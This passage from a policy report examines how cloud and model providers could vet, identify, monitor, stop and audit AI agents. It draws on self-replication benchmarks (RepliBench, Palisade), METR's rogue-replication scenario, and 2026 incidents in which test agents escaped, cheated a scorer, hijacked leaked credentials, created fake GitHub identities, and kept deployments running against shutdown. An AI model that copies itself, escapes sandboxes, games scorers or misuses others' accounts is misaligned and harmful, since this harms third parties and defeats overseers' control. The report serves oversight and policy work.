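Each of these is weak evidence alone, but a provider can combine them. Suppose two triggers each catch half of the harmful customers and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Either trigger alone would flag 500 harmful customers and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the two are unrelated and the provider acts only when both go off, it flags 250 harmful customers and about 100 harmless ones. Staff could investigate 350 cases properly, but not 10,000. The improvement would be smaller in practice because the triggers would overlap, since a fast-growing company may well open many servers and contact many addresses in the same week.

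Amazon already sells a service called GuardDuty, which checks network and account records for activity such as scanning and secret cryptocurrency mining. It mainly protects customers from intruders in their own accounts, but the same records could help a provider find a customer who is attacking others. The main costs are storing the records and paying people to follow up on alerts.

Spending is more useful to the company that runs the model. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, the wholesaler's million tokens a day would cost about $150 a month, 25 times the rent on its server. An agent that began working around the clock for someone else would show up on that bill first. Patient operators can still stay below any limit they know about. When the law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, customers split their deposits to avoid the reports, and Congress eventually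 made that a crime. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to catch customers who divide their work between companies, though American competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other.

### Giving agents identifiers

Even a perfect customer check gives the provider only one name for all of a customer's agents. *IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system its own identifier, which other people could use to find out, for example, whether the system holds a safety certificate or whom to contact to shut it down. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to shared systems that connect an agent's actions to the people responsible and help others detect and repair the damage it does.

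Cryptographic signatures can make an identifier hard to forge. The wholesaler creates a pair of linked keys and lists the public key beside its name in a register. Its control program signs every request with the private key. The accounting service that receives a request looks up the public key and checks the signature against it to identify the company responsible. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, has been drafting Web Bot Auth, a standard for signing requests from automated visitors to websites.

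The register could become very large. The research company IDC forecasts that more than 1.3 billion agents will be in operation by 2028, according to ITPro's report on Jakkal's conference speech. Many will exist for only a few minutes, because control programs can start helper agents for small jobs. It would be more practical to register the operators and let each number its own agents, much as a company registers one internet domain and then names its own machines. A fully public register would also let competitors see which agents a company uses, so it might be better to show the details only to someone with a complaint.

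Microsoft has gone furthest in turning identifiers into a product. Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, announced controls for businesses that subscribe to Microsoft 365 E7 or use Microsoft's security system, Project Perception. Riley (2026), in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*, describes how they work. Microsoft's software searches employees' computers for 60 types of agent, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and Microsoft is adding the ability to give each one an identity through its Entra Agent ID service. The software keeps a risk score for every agent, which rises when the agent's behaviour departs from what its user or organisation intended. Each agent gets only the permissions it needs for its current task, and never more authority than the person it works for. Amazon's AgentCore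 service also gives customers' agents their own identities and stores their credentials.

These products should help companies that have lost track of their agents, which may be most large companies. ITPro reports that Microsoft's own research found agents in daily use at 80 per cent of the Fortune 500. Jakkal warned that many organisations do not fully understand the risks. But a company's internal directory is of little use to outsiders. If the wholesaler's agent starts overloading a supplier's website, for example, the supplier cannot look it up in the wholesaler's Microsoft account.

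Identifiers also depend on the operator's cooperation. A fraudster can register under a false name, steal another company's key or send unsigned requests, and an escaped agent might keep using its former operator's key. As long as most agents have no identifier, a missing one proves nothing. Chan and colleagues argued that important services could create demand for identifiers, for example by refusing agents without them. A bank could reasonably refuse payment requests from such agents, but this would not help the wholesaler who receives a forged invoice by email and pays it by hand.

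### Stopping an agent

A provider's right to stop an agent comes mainly from its contract. Amazon Web Services' standard agreement lets it suspend an account immediately if the customer's use threatens Amazon's systems or anyone else's, may be fraudulent or could expose Amazon to liability. That covers a fraudster's agent and most faulty ones. It applies less clearly to an escaped agent that pays its bills and harms nobody, because running an agent without a human operator is not in itself a crime in the United States or the EU. The provider might have to show that somebody opened the account under a false name. But providers write their own terms and could require a reachable human operator for every account.

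Some limits work before anything goes wrong. Large providers set a quota on how many processors a new account can rent. If the quota allows five servers, an agent that copies itself needs a new account for every five copies. Spending caps are less dependable. A budget on Amazon Web Services or Google Cloud usually sends an alert and leaves the service running, and the cost data it uses can be hours old. A cap would not stop an agent running on a $6 fixed-price server, though it could limit what the agent spends at a model endpoint.

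When an agent is already doing harm, the order of the steps to stop it matters. Suppose several wholesalers report forged invoices from one server. An engineer first compares their reports with the provider's traffic records. If the times and addresses match, the engineer revokes the account's credentials before shutting down its servers, because an agent that still holds the credentials could start new servers faster than staff can shut them down. Temporary tokens the agent already has may keep working until they expire, often for an hour or more, unless the engineer blocks them separately.

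Next, the engineer cuts the server's connections to the internet but leaves it running. This stops the agent from sending invoices and preserves the server's memory, which may contain encryption keys and recent instructions that would be lost if the server were switched off. The engineer copies the memory and the disk, then suspends the account. The copies should stay sealed until an investigator obtains legal authority to read them, because the provider promised not to inspect its customers' data and the complaint may be wrong.

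The provider should also warn the companies that serve the model and send the agent's email. Otherwise, the fraudster can restore a backup elsewhere and keep using the same model and email accounts. A standing contact at each company would probably help more here than a sophisticated detection system.

Stopping a lawful service can do serious damage. If the provider shuts down the wholesaler's server after the control program sends a payment instruction but before it records the payment, the agent may restart, find the invoice marked unpaid and pay it again. Cutting the connections at the wrong moment can have the same effect. It is safer to let the agent finish its current action and then refuse the next one. A company that only rents out the server cannot see where one action ends, but the accounting service and the bank can withdraw permission for new payments while still letting the agent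 read records of old ones.

Microsoft's October controls follow this approach. Riley explains that the system may first restrict an agent with a rising risk score to reading data. It can also hold important actions until a person approves them, and it isolates or stops the agent only at the highest scores. The monitoring runs outside the agent's container, so a compromised agent cannot switch it off. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that the most trustworthy system will be "the one that enables us to trust the model the least". Microsoft also lets "Guardian Agents" investigate and contain other agents. People keep control of the rules, but a faulty Guardian Agent could stop a lot of legitimate work before anyone noticed.

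Selective blocking can help when a customer runs other services on the same server as its agent. If the wholesaler's web shop shares a server with its agent, the provider can let shoppers connect while blocking most connections that start from the server. The agent then cannot reach its model or the bank. The shop may lose some functions, such as card payments, but it stays online.

Providers have little contractual reason to take this trouble. Amazon's standard agreement limits its liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, which is $72 for a $6-a-month server. If the agent saves the wholesaler $5,000 a year, a wrongful suspension can cost the wholesaler far more than it can recover. A law could help by requiring a quick appeal, decided by someone other than the person who ordered the suspension. The provider should contact the customer before it acts unless harm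 is already under way. During an attack, it should stop the server first and hear the customer's case within hours.

### Proof and audit when the provider cannot look inside

Attestation can give a provider some evidence that an agent keeps a log or obeys a spending limit. Many modern processors contain a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. When the customer's software starts, the processor calculates the software's digital fingerprint. The provider or a regulator sends the processor a random number so that nobody can reuse an old answer. The processor signs the fingerprint and the number with a secret key from its manufacturer, and the provider or regulator compares the fingerprint with that of an approved program.

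A wholesaler could use this to show the provider, without revealing any invoices, that it runs a version of its control program that logs every action and refuses payments above €10,000. Bodea and colleagues built a similar system that isolates agents in protected machines and checks their outside actions against a policy.

The proof is only as useful as the limits in the approved program. A general-purpose control program such as OpenClaw can have the same fingerprint whether a wholesaler or a fraudster runs it, because the difference is in the instructions. The customer could include the instructions in the fingerprint, but the fingerprint would then change with every edit, and somebody would have to approve each new version. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the model at the endpoint or the web pages the agent reads, and either can change how the agent behaves. Reviewing the programs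 would probably cost more than the protected processors, which the large providers already rent out.

The hardware is also vulnerable. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, among others, published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to read a server's memory traffic, extract secret keys and forge attestations. It requires physical access to the machine, which a cloud provider has and its customers do not. The attack therefore undermines a provider's proof to a regulator much more than a customer's proof to the provider.

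In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully tested these methods in commercial use for checking AI work. Apple, Google and Meta have since put attestation into some of their AI services, but they use it to show users that the company cannot read their requests. Companies that run model endpoints can currently see what agents are asking for better than any other company in the chain, and they would lose that ability if they built their endpoints this way. A government that wants both privacy and monitoring will have to decide which requests these companies may still examine, perhaps with automatic filters inside the protected area that raise an alarm only for specified abuses.

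Outside auditors can check some of what attestation misses. They can sign a confidentiality agreement, visit a customer and read an agent's instructions and logs, which a cloud provider that competes with the customer should not see. An audit would be far too expensive for a customer renting a $6 server, but reasonable for a bank or hospital that runs thousands of agents.

Auditors can also test providers by trying to rent servers with forged documents, sending false complaints about a harmless agent, and measuring how long a provider takes to stop a simulated attack. This would be much cheaper than reading every customer file, and it would reveal providers that block harmless agents as well as those that are careless. But if providers choose and pay their own auditors, as companies usually do in financial auditing, the auditors might be lenient. A regulator could avoid that by assigning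 auditors itself and charging providers a fee.

### Matching the mechanisms to the agents

| Mechanism | A known customer's faulty agent | Deliberate misuse | An agent nobody controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | A working contact is usually enough | Raise the cost of an account, but front companies and forged papers get through | Make new accounts harder to open |
| Monitoring of use | Can warn the operator early | Catches noisy attacks better than quiet fraud | Useful if the agent copies itself or attacks others |
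| Agent identifiers | Lead quickly to the right agent and its owner | Weak unless important services refuse agents without one | May lead to the person who lost control |
| Powers to stop | Pause new actions and call the operator | Revoke credentials, isolate, copy the evidence and suspend | Essential, and the server and model companies must act together |
| Attestation and audit | Can show that limits and logs are in place | Little help against a general-purpose program with harmful instructions | Little help unless hosts or endpoints demand proof |

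## Tests and incidents that show whether agents can obtain and keep hosting

An agent that runs without an operator has to find a computer, install itself there, cover the cost and evade attempts to shut it down. Researchers have tested most of these steps, usually one at a time and often with simulated companies. In July 2026, agents also carried out some of these steps on real services during two tests that went wrong.

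### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a set of tests called RepliBench in 2025. It has 20 families of tasks in four groups. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists these groups as obtaining resources, copying a model's parameters from where they are stored, installing the model on new machines, and keeping it running there. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks of financial services.

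The usual score is pass@10, the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original tests, scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 families. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model reaches 50 per cent if only 6.7 per cent of its attempts succeed. This measure suits tasks that an agent can retry freely, such as installing software, better than identity checks, because a provider can reject an applicant who keeps failing. With two attempts, a model with that 6.7 per cent success rate would succeed at least once 13 per cent of the time.

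In the original results, models could rent servers but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracked 11 of the tasks over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because a real agent would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If four steps each succeed 60 per cent of the time, all four succeed only 13 per cent of the time.

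AISI's blog listed no newer RepliBench results as of late October 2026, so the latest public scores for renting servers and passing identity checks seem to come from models more than a year old. Today's models would probably score higher.

### What a simulated provider leaves out

Tests on a simulated cloud provider show whether an agent can fill in the forms, choose a suitable server and get its software running. An agent that fails these tests would probably fail with a real provider too.

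Success in a simulation is harder to interpret, because the simulation contains only the checks its designers thought of and has no victims who complain. A real provider may know that a card has a history of fraud, or that forty other accounts were opened from the same network address that morning. It may also review an account days after accepting the customer. Most tests end within hours, so they cannot show whether an agent would still have its server a month later.

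Researchers can't move the test to a real provider without its consent, because that could mean sending it forged documents. With that consent, a regulator could arrange the test as part of the mock applications that auditors might make.

Simulation can also make agents look safer than they are. AISI found a few cases in which models detected that they were being tested and acted differently.

### Copying from machine to machine

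The largest advance since RepliBench is in installation, one of the steps at which agents were weak in 2025. Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, asked an agent to break into another machine, copy a model and its control program there, and get the copy to answer requests, all as a single task. The commercial models could not copy themselves because their developers keep the parameters, so they copied an open-weight Qwen model instead.

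| Model | Runs refused | Working copy, among runs not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
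| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Anthropic's models rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. The refusals offer only weak protection, because they varied a great deal between models and anyone with an open-weight model's parameters can train it to refuse less.

In another experiment, the researchers rented four machines from small cloud providers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine with one prompt. The agent broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself, which did the same to the third. The copy on the third machine then did the same to the fourth. The whole process took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

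The targets were easy because each had one common weakness and no further defences, and the researchers had arranged for every copy to find the next machine. The agent also took over machines that somebody else had paid for instead of renting its own, so the results show almost nothing about identity checks except that an intruder can avoid them. If an agent broke into the wholesaler's server, the provider would see a customer that had passed every check.

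*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tested whether agents could keep the hosting they already had. The agents ran in a cloud system while an outside process repeatedly shrank their deployment, which is the set of running copies that the system maintains. One agent set up a backup deployment. Others kept enlarging the original as the process shrank it, or created far more deployments than they needed. Account quotas at an ordinary provider would probably catch the excess deployments.

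AI developers now have less reason to run such tests themselves. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the thresholds that trigger its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI has moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays releases. Governments that want regular results may have to pay for the tests.

### Could an agent survive with nobody in charge?

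In 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of what it called rogue replication. In its scenario, agents earn money, for example through online fraud, and use it to obtain AI chips and run more copies of themselves. METR argued that authorities would struggle to find and shut down the agents' hidden clusters of chips. The authors disagreed about how likely the agents were to reach a large scale.

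People who find the scenario plausible point to the number of AI chips already in private hands, including gaming cards that nobody tracks. Agents could pay people to buy chips in shops or set up front companies. They could also work in many separate groups, so that losing one would not expose the rest. Criminal networks have survived long police campaigns in a similar way.

The main counter-argument is that such agents would be constantly pursued. Every additional copy needs power, network connections and money, and leaves more traces. Even if fraud is hard to stop, payments for large amounts of computing power are easier to block. Legitimate companies would have far more chips and better models, so the agents would fall further behind each year. These are good reasons to doubt that agents could take over the chip supply, but weaker reasons to doubt that a few hundred copies could cause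 trouble for years.

A simple condition, like the one for the spread of a disease, shows what pursuit has to achieve. If each copy makes *n* attempts to copy itself before somebody shuts it down, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the number of copies grows only if

n × p > 1

In the Palisade tests, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded about a third of the time and a hop took about 54 minutes. If it made one attempt after another, each copy would have to last about 2 hours and 40 minutes for the number to grow. Against better-defended machines, with a success rate of 1 per cent, each copy would need 100 attempts, or nearly four days. A provider that acts on complaints within a day would then be fast enough, though a bulletproof host that never acts would not. (The sum leaves out copies that make several attempts at once, which would shorten these times, and the fact that owners repair their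 machines, which would lengthen them.)

Events in 2026 have weakened the sceptics' assumptions that a capable agent would depend on the few companies that run the best models, and that those companies could cut it off. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single A100, an older AI chip, and matched GPT-5.4 in the Palisade test. In July, AISI estimated that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

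It also no longer seems necessary to assume that an agent's goal would be independence. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, which discusses a METR study of agents inside AI companies, explains that training rewards models for solving problems by whatever means they find. According to METR, agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Extra computers can help with almost any task, so an agent might acquire them while trying to do what it was asked to do.

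The question of whether agents can pay for hosting has changed least. At an illustrative $2 an hour, a single rented chip costs about $1,460 a month, roughly 240 times as much as the wholesaler's server. A thousand agents renting one chip each would need about $1.5 million a month and would have to get it past banks and payment companies. None of these tests required an agent to pay for its own hosting for months, so the part of METR's scenario that depends on steady income remains speculative.

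Neoclouds may be a weak point because they rent out single chips by the hour, and one chip is far below the threshold of the American chip rule. Some small providers have asked customers for very little information. One participant in an online discussion of autonomous agents reported renting three machines with eight H100s each without any identity check. This is one anecdote, and practice surely varies, but an agent needs only one provider that does not check identity.

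### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, in a closed environment with its usual safeguards switched off. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents looked for ways to cheat, found a route to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts its users' AI models, datasets and small applications.

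Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that used an improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents could already produce the answers, and they broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make the answers look legitimate.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
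|---|---|
| 26 May | In a separate OpenAI experiment, agents set up a small relay application on Hugging Face under real users' accounts |
| 27 June | A security tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity; staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service and shuts it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet |
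| 9 July | Hugging Face's records show the first hostile action |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack |
| 12 July | Many agents' runs end and the attack weakens |
| 13 July | The last hostile action follows Hugging Face's decision to cut network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents and tells Hugging Face |
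| 21 July | OpenAI announces that it was responsible |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the agents' intrusion into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI tools. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the hostile activity lasted four and a half days and included about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face could end the agents' access to its systems, but it could not stop the agents and did not know whose they were.

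OpenAI could have stopped everything at once because it ran the agents, their control programs and the models. It also had the logs, but it did not identify the agents as its own until eleven days after the first hostile action and a week after the last. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

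Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signals that OpenAI missed. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". After the alert on 27 June, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The alert had worked, but the people who read it mistook hostile activity for a normal part of a hacking test. A cloud provider's staff could make the same mistake with a customer who does security research.

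Chance also helped end the attack. Many agents' runs finished early on 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The investigators do not know why so many runs finished then. If the coordinators had kept going, Hugging Face might have faced a stronger attack when it cut the connections.

The agents also used other companies' services. Fortune (2026) reports that they entered four accounts on four outside services with login details left exposed online. They used one account as a relay and temporary base. One of the companies was Modal, a smaller cloud provider that runs customers' code on demand. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* explains that a customer had published an application that ran code for anyone on the internet, without a login. The agents' code stayed inside that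 customer's closed environment, and Modal's platform worked as designed.

The agents got outside hosting without renting it. An identity check would not have prevented this, because the customers were real. Checking OpenAI's identity would not have helped either, because OpenAI is easy to identify. Modal could have helped by warning about applications that let strangers run code, and any of the four services could have looked for login details that its customers had leaked.

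The relay on Hugging Face in May is a milder example of the same problem. OpenAI found that agents had collected six users' exposed access tokens, which work like passwords, and used one to create the relay. It has found no evidence connecting this to the July attack. An order to close that user's account would have removed the relay, but the agents had five other tokens and were still running on OpenAI's computers.

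### Fake identities on a live service

AISI had its own incident later that month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

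In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created several fake identities on the code-sharing platform GitHub and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. Other agents later found and reused accounts that Mythos 5 had left behind. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took over one of these accounts, registered with outside networking companies and made a server on its test machine reachable from the internet.

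These are small steps compared with renting a server for months, but real companies accepted the registrations. This is better evidence about sign-up checks than a test with a simulated provider, at least for services that ask for little more than an email address. A company that requires a passport and a working payment card would be a harder test.

On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun about three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI warned GitHub, whose service the agents had misused, and GitHub then helped remove what the agents had left behind.

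### Where the two kinds of evidence differ

Tests like RepliBench treat hosting as something an agent has to buy, but in the Hugging Face incident, agents used accounts and applications that other people had left open. If that is typical, a government that only checks new customers will miss much of the problem. It could also require hosts to cancel leaked credentials quickly and to contact customers when activity on an old account suddenly changes. For example, a host might call a wholesaler whose little-used invoice server begins relaying traffic for strangers.

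The incidents also involved many agents at once. Researchers usually score a single agent, but the agents at OpenAI shared credentials and tools, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. A success rate for one agent could therefore understate what a large group can do. The group was also easier to notice, because its heavy use of the internal service caused the outage that alerted OpenAI on 5 July.

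Most tests also leave out how companies respond. A benchmark can show that an agent copied itself in an hour, but not whether an engineer would dismiss the warning as harmless or how long a victim would take to find out whom to call. For hosting rules, those delays may matter as much as the agent's skill.

Incidents are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens, because nobody knows how many agents tried something similar and failed, or succeeded without anyone noticing. The Palisade tests counted failures and refusals and gave successive models the same task, so they could show rapid improvement. AISI's figure of 10 runs in 122 comes from a hacking exercise with open internet access and no misuse filters, so it would be wrong to apply it to invoice agents.

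In both incidents the agents started on a testing organisation's own computers and kept access to them until the end, so they did not have to pay rent or keep running after their main server was closed. A provider and a model company could test both abilities directly by giving an agent a small budget, a rented server and an agreed limit on what it may do, then asking it to stay online for a month. The provider's abuse team would know that a test was under way but not which account to look for.

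## China in 2026: cloud companies promote agents while the state restricts them

In March 2026 Chinese authorities warned government offices and state-owned companies not to install OpenClaw, the ready-made control program that runs on a $6 server, on office computers. In the same weeks, Chinese cloud companies were installing it for customers for free. This is a rare example of how cloud providers respond when a state tries to limit agents, although the limits applied almost entirely to users rather than to the companies that rented out the servers.

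### Free installation, then warnings

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, wrote OpenClaw and made its code public. Chinese users call it the "AI lobster" because of its red logo, according to China Daily (2026). On 9 March, Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Offer Free OpenClaw Installations to Boost Cloud Services* (2026) reported that Tencent, ByteDance and other companies were offering free installation and tutorials to attract cloud customers. OpenClaw is awkward to set up, so a company that installed it for people could sign up customers who had never rented a server.

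Caixin's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026) describes other offers, including Alibaba Cloud's JVS Claw, a phone app for people who cannot code, and Baidu AI Cloud's DuClaw, which runs the agent through a website with nothing to install. Some local governments offered grants. The promotion suited national policy. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) notes that the five-year plan released in early March calls for AI in all the main sectors of the economy.

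Free installation makes commercial sense because customers keep paying for the model their agent uses. Yang Fangxian, the founder of 53AI, told Caixin that two OpenClaw tasks cost about 1 yuan (14 cents) with a Chinese model and $9 with a foreign one. Tianyi Cloud, part of the state-owned China Telecom, has advertised an ordinary server for 28.8 yuan (about $4) a year. A customer whose agent did two such tasks a day would spend 365 yuan a year on the Chinese model, nearly thirteen times the server rent. Some of that money goes to separate model companies such as Moonshot AI, but Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance all sell their own models. These four can use cheap servers to attract model customers, and they earn more when those customers' agents do more work.

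On 10 March the national cybersecurity centre, CNCERT, warned that OpenClaw's default security settings were "extremely fragile". CNCERT comes under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to Trivium China's *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026). The Chinese text of the warning, in Huanqiu's *国家互联网应急中心发布关于OpenClaw安全应用的风险提示*, describes four dangers: a web page with hidden instructions can trick the agent into leaking passwords and keys; the agent can misunderstand its user and delete emails or business data; some plug-ins are malicious; and the program itself has serious flaws that attackers can exploit. The warning mentions that the main Chinese cloud platforms all offer one-click deployment, but it addresses its advice to organisations and individual users.

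A day later, Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Several had to report existing installations to their superiors so that the software could be checked and possibly removed. The reported notices did not stop private companies from using the agent or cloud companies from hosting it. International Intrigue's *Why China is raising lobsters* attributes the narrow scope partly to timing, since OpenClaw had become popular in China only a few weeks earlier.

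### What the March guidance asks of cloud providers

CNCERT and the Cyber Security Association of China followed with fuller guidance on 22 March, which has separate advice for individual users, companies, cloud providers and developers. Xinhua's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, developers* (2026) lists what it asks of cloud providers:

- assess the basic security of the cloud hosts that customers rent, and harden them;
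- deploy suitable security protections and integrate them into the service;
- strengthen the security of data and of the supply chain, which includes software from outside.

The guidance does not bind cloud companies. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) describes its contents as recommendations. *China issues detailed AI agent OpenClaw guidance as regulators deepen intervention* (MLex, 2026) nevertheless describes a shift towards "more hands-on governance". A Chinese cloud company would be unwise to ignore advice from a body under its regulator.

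A provider hosting the wholesaler's invoice agent might close unused network connections and check the ready-made copy of OpenClaw for malicious plug-ins. These steps would protect the wholesaler from attackers, but they would not stop a fraudster from securing a server just as well and using it to send forged invoices. The three requests do not cover identifying who operates an agent, monitoring what it does to other people or shutting it down.

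The authorities knew that an agent could misbehave without an attacker. Cui cites an official alert that OpenClaw agents might ignore their users' instructions and take unauthorised actions. International Intrigue reports that Alibaba caught one of its experimental agents getting past the company's firewall to mine cryptocurrency. Hardening a server against intruders does little to stop an agent already running on it.

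Older Chinese laws already put heavier duties on hosts, which may be one reason why the guidance could be so light.

| Text | Binding on hosts? | Effect on a company that rents a server to a Chinese wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Law against telecom and online fraud (2022) | Yes | Must establish the wholesaler's real identity before it provides cloud services |
| Criminal Law | Yes | Commits an offence, in serious cases, if it knowingly provides hosting for an online crime |
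| Civil Code | Yes | Must pass on a victim's complaint and take "necessary measures", or share liability for further harm |
| OpenClaw guidance (March 2026) | No | Should secure the server |
| National practice guide on agents (July 2026) | No | Can use it as a model for safe installation, operation and removal |

Unlike the proposed American identity check, the anti-fraud law also covers domestic customers. To rent a server in China, an escaped agent would have to borrow or steal a real person's identity, or find a host that broke the law.

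The practice guide comes from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026) reports that the draft of 31 March included cloud security and the control of "shadow agents", which employees install without approval, but excluded commercialised systems. The draft would therefore have covered a company that put OpenClaw on a rented server, but probably not a packaged service such as DuClaw, although its provider can see and control far more. According to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, the committee released the final guide on 1 July. Its title refers to intelligent agents in general, whereas the draft had named OpenClaw.

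### What the providers changed

Cloud companies responded mainly with security features and written advice. Alibaba Cloud's *Your OpenClaw might be compromised! Secure it now* tells customers to let only approved network addresses reach the agent, and offers a one-click way to cut off public access on its simpler servers. The company's *Best practices for secure O&M of OpenClaw* (2026) shows companies how to install OpenClaw on many servers at once and remove it from all of them. Huawei Cloud's *OpenClaw Risk Notice and Security Suggestions* (2026) asks customers to read and acknowledge a list of risks, including OpenClaw's lack of permission isolation, before they deploy it.

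Most of this leaves customers to secure their own servers, and many won't. Tencent Cloud's *腾讯云轻量应用服务器部署 OpenClaw*, a guide to running the program on the company's small servers, says that few people secure a server after a one-click deployment. It then explains which connections to block and how to replace passwords with keys. A provider could protect more people by blocking those connections before it hands over the server.

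It is hard to say how much of this the guidance caused. Two days before the guidance appeared, Caixin reported that cloud companies were promoting isolation from the user's computer as a safety advantage. Providers also have their own reasons to keep intruders out, since a hijacked server can be used to attack others and lead to complaints.

The guidance may have brought the cloud companies business. It advises individuals to keep OpenClaw off their everyday work computers and run it on a separate device, in a container (a closed-off software environment) or in a virtual machine, which cloud companies rent out. Tianyi Cloud has advertised "security-isolated" OpenClaw servers at up to 85 per cent off. Engineers at Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, told Caixin that moving the agent to the cloud does not remove the risk unless the provider also isolates its network, confines its code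 and keeps audit logs.

Cloud companies kept launching agent products. On 13 March Baidu opened a discussion forum where only agents may post. The same day, a centre under the police ministry warned that many OpenClaw installations were open to attack from the internet. According to DoNews, Baidu launched DuMate, a version of OpenClaw for companies' own machines, on 22 March, the day of the guidance. On 2 April Tencent Cloud released ClawPro, which it says can give a company its own agents within ten minutes. ClawPro also adds controls on spending and security.

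This fits the earlier penalty model. The March measures added no penalty for hosting a harmful agent, so providers had no new reason to refuse anyone. The notices to state bodies cost providers little revenue, because they earn no server rent from a program running on an office computer. Providers did have a reason to offer security features, which helped sell the product to nervous companies.

On 8 May the Cyberspace Administration and two economic ministries gave the providers further encouragement by issuing a joint policy on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes it as the first Chinese document to treat agents as future infrastructure that needs governing in its own right. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes it as a plan to standardise agents and spread their use. The broader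 goal is 70 per cent adoption of smart devices and agents by 2027, according to Caixin's *China issues guidelines to standardize AI agent development* (2026). A cloud company that read the warnings and the targets together could reasonably conclude that Beijing wanted more agents, with better security.

### Why Doubao and Qwen dropped user-built agents

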